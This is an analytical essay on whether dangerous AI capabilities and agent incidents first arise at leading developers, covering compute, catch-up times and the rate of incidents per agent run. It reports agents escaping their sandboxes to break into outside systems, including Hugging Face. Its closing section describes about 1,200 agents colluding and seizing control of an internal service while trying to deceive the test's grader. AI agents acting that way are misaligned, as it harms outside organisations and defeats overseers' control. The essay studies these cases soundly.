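# Whether the most dangerous AI capabilities and incidents appear first at the leading developers

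## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

AI developers differ greatly in computing power and in how capable their best models are. Many people who work on AI safety believe that dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, appear first at the few companies with the strongest models. They expect the same of serious accidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software themselves. They usually argue that these companies have the most computing power for training and testing, and that their agents are the best at programming and hacking.

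In September 2026 the known incidents seemed to fit this belief. The public cases of agents breaking into outside systems had come from a handful of American companies. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in July. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic also made the most capable systems at the time, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*. China had nearly 1,000 large language models, according to the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, but no major developer there had acknowledged a comparable incident.

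On 17 September, a reporter in Shanghai asked Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, about American calls to slow AI development. Xu wondered whether American developers can feel a "type of risk" that Chinese developers cannot, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He said the Americans have so much computing power that "maybe only they themselves know" how advanced their models are. He added that Chinese models are mostly open and their progress is fairly easy to follow, according to IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), which draws on Huawei's own account of the session. He concluded that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can feel the risks too.

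Xu offered this as a guess, and it suits Huawei, which is China's main domestic supplier of the computers that train advanced models. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) also reports a similar remark by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who said that progress is faster in the United States and that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" as a result. Thorbecke thought Chinese cases were only a matter of time. A mild one emerged in October, when Tencent acknowledged that agents it was using to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Outside researchers had recorded 2,818 attempts, most of them unsuccessful, to get information from a rival's map service, such as which entrances people use at parks and zoos. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* describes this as apparently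 the first such admission by a major Chinese company, and as less egregious than the American cases.

Xu's remark could mean that Chinese models lack the dangerous abilities, that they have them but nothing has gone badly wrong yet, or that something has gone wrong and nobody noticed. To tell these apart, we need to define some terms.

### The terms

A leading developer, or frontier developer, is a company whose best model ranks at or near the top of current capability measures, whether or not the public can use that model. Unreleased models count because companies use new models internally, which is called internal deployment, often well before releasing them. Dwarkesh Patel put the gap at about six months in 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, he noted that the best model then available had been in use inside its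 developer since February.

The argument involves two kinds of computing power, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Running compute is the computing power used to run the finished model for customers, for testing, and for agents working inside the company. A company can have plenty of one without the other. For example, a cloud provider may run other people's models on a huge scale without ever having trained a strong one itself.

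An AI agent differs from a chatbot in using tools, meaning that it operates a command line, a browser, a code repository or other software. Unlike a chatbot's answers, an agent's commands take effect at once, without a person having to act on them. An agent run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to finish. Cotra told Patel that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

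A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if used, even if the model never uses it. For example, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. These results are evidence about capability, but they do not count as incidents because the testers asked for the attacks and the targets were simulations.

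An agent incident occurs when an agent takes a consequential action that its operator, the person or company running it, did not authorise. Journalists often use the looser term "gone rogue" for such an agent. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who found the Tencent agents, says in Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* that if someone asks an agent for a bank balance but forgets to supply the login details, the agent should not hack the bank. The Tencent case is borderline under the stricter definition because, although Tencent did not intend the browsing, no one has shown that it caused much damage.

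Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. The same intrusion can be misuse or an agent incident depending on what the operator intended, and outsiders often have to take the operator's word for it. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), relaying a report from the security news site BleepingComputer, describes an AI hacking tool that got into the systems of the American company WorkOS in October 2026 and copied customers' contact details and sales conversations. A security researcher then said that the tool had strayed out of a test by accident. WorkOS and an outside forensic firm confirmed that the researcher's tool was responsible. The intrusion was an agent incident if the researcher's account of the accident is right, but it would have been misuse if the researcher had targeted WorkOS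 on purpose.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). GLM-5.3 and many other Chinese models are open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their strongest models on services they control, where they can restrict how people use them.

### Three claims that people run together

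Someone who says that the danger starts with the leading developers may mean any of the following:

- (a) The capability claim: a dangerous capability first exists in a leading developer's model.
- (b) The incident claim: the first serious agent incidents happen at leading developers.
- (c) The harm claim: most of the eventual harm comes from leading developers.

As an invented example, suppose that a company called Alder trains the world's strongest model in January, and tests show that the model can break into hospital networks. Alder keeps it on its own servers. In March, one of Alder's agents gets into a supplier's system during a test and does $2 million of damage before staff stop it. In November, a smaller company called Birch publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Over the next two years, criminals use copies of Birch's model in 400 attacks, which cost hospitals $900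 million. The capability and the first serious incident both appeared first at Alder, but Alder accounts for only about 0.2 percent of the harm.

The example is plausible. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager point out in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a 2023 policy paper with the same title, that the most advanced models are harder to train than to use, so far more people can misuse one than build one. The capability lag, which is the wait between an Alder and a Birch, can also be short. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated it at around four months for GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times.

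The incident claim can also fail while the capability claim holds. Whether an agent escapes depends partly on how well its operator has confined it, and a single researcher can fail to confine an agent much weaker than the best. The company running an agent also may not have made the model. Tencent, for example, was evaluating third-party models and said that its own Hunyuan models were not the source of the activity. The incident claim as worded above is about where the agent was running, so an accident at a university with a leading developer's model would count against it, even though the accident might support the capability claim.

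Xu's remark is mostly a version of the capability claim. He was talking about the level models have reached, and the absence of Chinese incidents would follow from that. He did not say where most of the harm would eventually come from.

### The argument in numbered form

No single author sets out the whole argument. Its parts come from several people, and put together they run as follows:

1. The developers that spend the most training compute get the strongest models.
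2. The developers with the most running compute carry out the most agent runs.
3. Strong software and hacking skills make an unauthorised action consequential, because a skilled agent gets into systems where a weak one would simply fail.
4. Therefore serious agent incidents concentrate at the developers with the most compute.

The premise about training compute supports the capability claim because, if dangerous abilities come with general strength, the strongest model should have them first. The premises about agent runs and skill support the incident claim, since more runs create more chances for something to go wrong and a more skilled agent does more damage when it does. None of these premises directly supports the harm claim. That claim also requires either that dangerous capabilities spread slowly or that an accident at a leading developer could be far worse than whatever happens elsewhere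 later.

Even the step to the conclusion assumes that the same companies lead in both kinds of compute, and that their agents are not so much better behaved or confined that the effect of their larger numbers disappears.

The link between training compute and dangerous capability comes from the 2023 paper, and Xu's recent comment about "massive computing power" makes a similar link. Patel is the nearest source for running compute. He expects that from 2028 most of the world's compute will belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that better software may let them run more copies of their models on the same hardware. He admitted in the same conversation that he had not yet published his reasoning for this forecast. The claim that more runs would also mean more incidents is a further inference.

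Cotra comes closest to the full argument. She was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and Patel asked her whether it counted for or against open models. She granted that many of the frightening things leading models do now will be common in open models within a couple of years, but said that "at any given point in time" the leading systems are by far the ones to worry about most. She argued that by the time an open model can carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the leading models will be capable of something more extreme. The leading models are also inside the AI company, next to an enormous pool of compute that an agent could use if it obtained an employee's credentials.

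This clearly supports the skill premise. It also comes close to the harm claim, but for a reason that the Alder example leaves out. On Cotra's view, Alder would have a much stronger model by November, and a failure of that model might do more harm than everything the criminals did with Birch's. So the answer depends heavily on what kind of harm one expects. The followers and their open models could easily account for most of the harm if it comes as many separate attacks of moderate size. The leaders would account for most of it if it comes as one catastrophe that only the most capable agents could cause, however fast the leaders' older capabilities spread.

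In her written retrospective of 28 August 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra discusses the scale and severity of the incident and does not argue from compute. Six months earlier, she writes, the typical documented case was a single agent that tampered with the tests on its own work or opened an answer file, whereas this incident involved more than 1,000 agents working together. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company. The contrast between the earlier cases and this incident fits the premise that more capable agents cause more serious incidents. But much of what alarmed her was the agents' disposition to cooperate and pursue ambitious goals, which greater skill does not by itself explain.

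### The idea in 2023

The older part of the argument entered the policy debate when agents were still a minor concern. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, unprecedented hacking ability, and evading human control. The word "could" extends the definition to models not yet known to have such capabilities. They did not think the models of 2023 had reached this point, and they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew for certain that a model had.

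To identify the models in advance, Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as a first approach, looking at those whose training used more than some very large amount of compute. Lawmakers have since turned this idea into compute thresholds. Anderljung and colleagues expected the compute for such a model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so the rules would affect only a "handful of well-resourced companies". Some of the paper's contributors worked for such companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they write in the summary that suspicion for this reason is healthy.

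The 2023 version of the claim is narrower than the one people hold today. The paper lists three regulatory problems: dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a model in public use from causing harm, and models spread beyond their developers. It does not list damage done by agents during a company's own tests as a separate problem. Its definition also leaves out dangerous specialised models, such as one that searches for toxic compounds. So the paper gives reason to think that the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models probably appear first at a leading developer, but not that every dangerous capability does. Even for general-purpose models, Anderljung and colleagues treat compute as a provisional guide, since good data and new algorithms can also make a model one of the most capable.

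## Why would the developer with the most compute reach a dangerous capability first?

Anderljung and colleagues used compute as a rough guide to which models might be dangerous. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a small mathematical model of who reaches a capability first and who gets it later. They began with the fact that training keeps getting cheaper. Training a program to correctly label 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

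Pilz and colleagues argue that large developers mostly keep their advantage even if small ones can soon afford what only large ones can afford today, because the large developers also get more for their money.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Suppose a developer spends an amount i on training. Hardware prices determine how many operations b the money buys, so b = H(i). The quality of the algorithms determines the model's performance p with that many operations, so p = A(b) = A(H(i)). Better chips raise H and better algorithms raise A, so the same amount of money buys higher performance every year.

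Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing working code. Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains a given capability once its performance passes a certain level.

As efficiency rises, reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money each year, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed sum also buys higher performance each year, which they call the performance effect. It applies to a developer with a billion dollars as well as to one with a million.

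They illustrate this with three kinds of developer: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a mid-sized company, and an individual or small research group. At first, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the mid-sized company after a second, and the individual or small group after a third. By then, the large investor's models are far past the level needed for X and may have reached a further capability. The large investor therefore keeps reaching new capabilities first, but the other developers reach each one soon after.

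If performance always rises with spending, and the relationship is the same for every developer, then whoever spends the most at any moment has the best model and reaches each capability level first. In practice, some developers get more performance for the same money because they have better methods or data. The argument therefore depends on whether those differences are small compared with the differences in spending.

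Pilz and colleagues acknowledge three simplifications: spending stays constant, everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. The first two mostly understate the leader's advantage. Leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others, with GPT-3 costing about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million by 2023. They also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. The third simplification leaves out ways for small developers to catch up. They can pay to use a strong model, download an open-weight one, or steal one, but none of these routes gives them a capability before the leader has it.

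The first developer to have a dangerous capability may not be the first to notice it. Without rigorous testing, the developer may miss it, and outsiders may discover it after the model's release. In the version of their paper published at AAAI, a large AI conference, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) conclude that large investors are "likely the first to discover dangerous capabilities". They say that hacking and social manipulation, in particular, probably arise first in the best general-purpose models.

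### What happens at a ceiling?

The leader's advantage lasts only as long as better performance is still possible and useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so more compute can now barely improve them. And if an app needs to recognise only a fixed set of voice commands, making it better at rare words will not make it more useful.

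Once performance reaches a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping the leader, but the access effect still helps everyone else, so the followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect a similar but weaker result if returns to extra compute diminish quickly.

For dangerous capabilities, a ceiling shortens the time the leader spends ahead, but it does not change who got there first. It probably matters more for some dangers than for others. A tool for designing a harmful substance might need only to be good enough, after which a better tool adds little. Breaking into networks is more like a contest, because defenders improve too. Pilz and colleagues point out that in trading and lawsuits a small lead over a rival can bring large rewards, and the same seems to be true of hacking.

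### How long does a follower need to catch up?

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training, a follower spends $100 million, and neither changes its budget. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, the follower gets the tenfold improvement it needs to reach the leader's present level in log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7, years. By then the leader's billion has also become ten times as effective, so the follower is still behind by a factor of ten.

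A tenfold gap is realistic. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) combined. The fourfold rate is also close to published estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the compute available per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3, which multiply to about 3.9.

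The figure for algorithms is very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. He put 80 percent probability on a reduction between 2-fold and 50-fold. The table repeats the example for this range, including the 1.3-fold gain from hardware each time.

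| Yearly gain from software | Combined with hardware | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 2.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.9 times | 1.7 years |
| 10 times | 13 times | 11 months |
| 50 times | 65 times | 7 months |

So the same gap in spending could give a leader a lead of more than two years or barely half a year, but in every row the leader reaches the capability first.

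The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues compare many models statistically and get a central figure of 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a high estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He looked at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, which is close to what a follower tries to do. But his result depends on how the levels are averaged, and the median is only 16.

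Ho acknowledges that the data are bad. Developers often do not disclose training compute, and some ways of fitting a line through the few available points give absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. One of his papers assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that without this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

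Some of the fastest estimates may also reflect distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and needed about 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation can therefore let a developer catch up with very little compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, and Ho notes that distillation does not let a developer reach higher capabilities than before with the same compute. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, distillation strengthens the access effect without adding to the performance effect.

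Some algorithmic improvements also favour the leader because they help much more at large scale than at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. Ho reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The team estimates that at around 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a more extreme hypothetical, in which one improvement brings a 2-fold gain at 10¹⁵ operations and a 1,000-fold gain at 10²⁵.

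If this pattern holds for today's models, a follower gains less from each new idea than the leader does, and catching up takes longer than the table shows. But Gundlach's team ran no experiment larger than about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated far beyond that. The effect is also probably modest between two developers whose budgets differ only tenfold, since both train at an enormous scale.

Real budgets do not stay constant either. According to November 2026 summaries in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though this covers all their compute and not just training. If the leader in the example tripled its spending every year and the follower's stayed flat, the gap would grow from tenfold to about sixtyfold by the time the follower reached the leader's old level. If both tripled their spending every year, the follower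 would reach that level in about 11 months, with the leader still spending ten times as much.

Measured lags are shorter than this. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. Closing a tenfold gap in four months would require a thousandfold gain a year, so the followers are probably getting help from the leaders' models, or the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in total spending.

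### From compute to risk

So far, performance has been used as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, separate the two. They defend the use of training compute in law as a first filter for finding risky models, reasoning that more compute correlates with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. But they say that none of these correlations is perfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

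Loss is a measure of a model's errors, for example in predicting the next word of a text. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute increases, and they call these relationships scaling laws. This is the best-supported step in the argument linking compute to dangerous capabilities. But each scaling law applies to a given design and training method, and a developer who changes the method can get a lower loss from the same compute. The laws also summarize past results and may not continue to hold.

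The link from loss to capability is less regular. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of these, even larger models did better again. On other tasks, an ability seemed to appear suddenly while the loss was falling smoothly.

Some of these jumps may come from how testers score the task. Heim and Koessler mention mathematics problems, where only the exact answer counts. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes the task in about 11 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step, it finishes in about 60 percent. A fairly small improvement in each step therefore looks like a large jump in the final score.

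This is a fair objection to treating a jump as proof that the leader has something entirely new. The follower with 80 percent reliability is closer behind than the scores suggest. It can also try again, and ten attempts give it about a 68 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent and failure has no consequences. But the leader still comes first, since its model is better under either scoring method. For some dangers, the all-or-nothing score is also the relevant one, because an intrusion that stops one step short of the valuable data may do little harm.

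The link from capability to risk is the weakest. A more capable model is useful for more harmful purposes, and people will probably use it more widely and rely on it for more important work. But much of the risk lies outside the model and depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to cause harm, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures. Heim and Koessler add that a more capable model can be safer in some ways, since it may make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick. They say it is currently impossible to tell which tendency is stronger.

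The harm claim depends on the whole chain, including this last link, while the capability claim depends only on the part from compute to capability.

### Did GPT-5 break the pattern?

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a counterexample to the idea that a more capable model needs more training compute. It was better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, at many useful tasks, but probably used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

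This is because of how OpenAI trained it. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Until 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers learned to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. For instance, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an older one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

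Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. That reason was weaker a year later, when Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, which would soon make it a large part of total compute.

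GPT-5 was not the only case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the larger models, did not clearly beat its competitors. GPT-4.5 may have disappointed OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

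The biggest training run does not reliably produce the best model, but one can still argue that compute decides who leads if we count all the compute a developer uses for research and development, not only the final run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on this compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Learning to post-train a model well takes a lot of trial and error, and a company with more compute can try more things. On this view, GPT-5's final run was cheap because OpenAI had spent so much on experiments.

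This reply is plausible. If it is right, the premise that the developers with the most training compute get the strongest models still holds, as long as training compute includes the compute used for experiments. Counting experiments also makes the premise harder to check. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the compute used in one training run from the model's size and the amount of training data, but they know much less about a company's experiments.

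### Does the shift to reasoning open the field?

By contrast, Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many more companies may produce frontier models if progress no longer depends mainly on ever larger pre-training runs. Regulators could then no longer rely on watching a few well-known firms.

Caputo was right that the source of progress was changing. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but by only 6 points a year among models without such reasoning. But companies that Caputo listed among the leaders in January 2025 still lead the index. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's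 *AI software progress*.

Reasoning also needs a lot of compute, which may be part of the reason. During reinforcement learning, the model makes many long attempts at each task, and in use it produces a long chain of working before each answer. Both favour a company with a lot of hardware. But compute spent in use weakens the argument in one respect, because anyone with a large budget and access to a strong model can let it work on a problem for longer than its developer did in testing. A customer could then be the first to find a dangerous capability in a leading developer's model.

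### How much do methods matter?

The argument of Pilz and colleagues depends on developers being about equally good at turning compute into performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tested this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to separate four influences on the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark: training compute, improvements shared by all developers, advantages specific to one developer, and factors specific to a single model.

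For the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The top model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method contributed a factor of 7.5. But across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 percent of the differences in score.

These figures are consistent with each other. A model needs an enormous amount of compute to score near the top, but across models in general, performance also depends heavily on who made them and how. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, relative to small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A tenfold disadvantage in spending is well within this spread, so a follower with an unusually good method could in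 principle overtake a leader.

In practice, such advantages seem to have mostly helped developers make cheap models that perform well for their size. There is weak evidence that companies focusing on small models are more efficient. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, but it was the top model at the end of the period because OpenAI put a huge amount of compute into it.

The 80 to 90 percent figure may be out of date, because the data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. MMLU-Pro is also a broad test, which makes it a poor measure of any one dangerous skill. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a test of hard mathematics, the spread in efficiency rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, possibly because some developers had focused on mathematics. Compute still accounted for about three quarters of the best models' performance.

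A developer could concentrate on programming or hacking in the same way. In Epoch AI's figures for September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. So compute probably determines which few companies can be first, but it is much less useful for predicting which of them will be first at a particular skill.

### Specialised biological models

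The case above is much weaker for models that do one scientific task than for general-purpose models, and weakest in biology. Pilz and colleagues concede that some dangerous capabilities may first arise in highly specialised models that need little compute. They mention models that predict how a virus's proteins interact with its host, which could help someone develop a biological weapon.

Their example of how little compute such a model can need is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It required about 10²⁰ operations, around a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a single A100, a common data-centre chip, could perform that many operations in about four days at full speed. AlphaFold is a widely used research tool and is not itself a dangerous capability, but it shows that a model can excel at an important biological task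 without frontier-scale compute.

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that specialised biological tools typically take about one hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, allowed for this difference by setting its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, one thousandth of the threshold for other models. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million at an optimistic rental price, so 10²³ operations would cost about $70,000. Many universities and small companies could afford that, although it excludes the cost of staff and failed experiments.

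More compute also leads less reliably to greater capability in specialised biological tools. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have not established scaling laws for these tools as they have for language models, and that other factors, such as data quality, matter much more. If so, a laboratory with unusually good measurements might be the first to reach a dangerous capability, and it might not be on any list of leading AI companies.

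They separately consider language models trained on large amounts of biological sequence data, such as ESM3, which can do many different tasks. More compute may well make these models more capable, as it does for ordinary language models, but evidence on this was also scarce in 2024. So even within biology, compute may be a better guide to capability for some models than for others.

A leader's stronger models may also help less against biological threats than against hacking. A company with the leading model can use it to find and fix security weaknesses before attackers exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works as well in biology, where even a very good protein model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

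This exception has limits. The figures date from 2023 and 2024, and AlphaFold is older. They show that a capable biological model can be trained with little compute, but the most capable one today may take far more. Someone would also have to make the weapon after designing it on a computer, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratory equipment and screening of DNA orders could stop people at that stage. AlphaFold also came from a leading developer, Google DeepMind, and may have needed the company's researchers even though it did not need its huge supply of compute.

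General-purpose models are also becoming common in biology. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that 17 percent of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged the use of language models, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. This is weak evidence of danger, since some of those researchers may only have wanted help with their writing. But a person without much training might need a general-purpose model to choose a specialised tool, run it and interpret the results. In that case the dangerous capability would come from using the two together, and it could appear first when a leading developer's model became good enough to operate tools that anyone can download.

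Toner and Fist, who reported on a series of workshops about how to define frontier AI, left open how to treat narrow models such as AlphaFold. They thought governments would probably need to manage risks from both kinds of model, but perhaps under different rules.

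## Why would running more agents produce more serious incidents?

Training compute helps explain which developer gets a dangerous capability first, but a model can't cause an incident unless someone runs it. The claim that the most dangerous incidents appear first at the leading developers therefore depends on how much compute a developer has for running models, which limits how many agents it can run.

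### Where the runs come from

A large developer runs many agents that no customer sees, including some that are being tested. Before releasing a model, the developer wants to know the most it can do, so testers give it hard tasks and a lot of time, and they switch off safeguards that would get in the way. OpenAI runs its hacking evaluations without the filters that block high-risk hacking work in its released products, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. With the filters on, the test would measure the filters as well as the model. Anthropic likewise tested Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). To limit the danger, developers run such tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, tools and networks an agent can reach.

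Reinforcement learning also needs many runs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed records of millions of runs from training and testing. Internal deployment adds more runs, sometimes of models that will never go on sale. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Only a few of its staff used that model, but a few people can start a very large number of agents.

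### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that one run causes a serious incident, and N the number of runs. The expected number of incidents is Np. If the runs are independent, the chance that all of them pass without an incident is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Runs | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
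| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

If a model causes a serious incident in about one of every 10,000 runs, a laboratory that runs it 1,000 times will probably see none and may conclude that the model is safe. A company that runs the same model 100,000 times, with the same care, should expect about ten.

The small laboratory may also overestimate how much its clean runs show. With N clean runs, it can rule out only values of p above roughly 3/N, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 330. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

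A company with ten times as many runs as its rival can still have the same number of incidents if its rate per run is a tenth as high.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking evaluations and found three cases in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) says the search covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents. That is about 1 run in 23,500, the one real figure available for the formula. At this rate, a laboratory with 1,000 similar runs would have about a 4 percent chance of at least one such run, and one with 10,000 would have about a 35 percent chance.

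Six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 64,000. The cases also happened because of mistakes in how the test environments connected to the internet, and the same models might have a much lower p in an environment without such mistakes. Because p depends on the setting as well as the model, a developer cannot measure it once and use it everywhere.

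### The Hugging Face incident

The formula for the chance of at least one incident assumes that no run affects any other, but OpenAI's runs in July 2026 affected each other a great deal.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a known flaw in a piece of software into a working attack.

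The warnings began in May, when agents in OpenAI's training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. One agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. In late June, agents took administrator control of the service. OpenAI's staff looked into an alert on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline, replaced it with a clean copy and let the tests resume on 7 July.

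OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They put much of their effort into deceiving the program that scored the test so it would pass them on tasks they could not solve.

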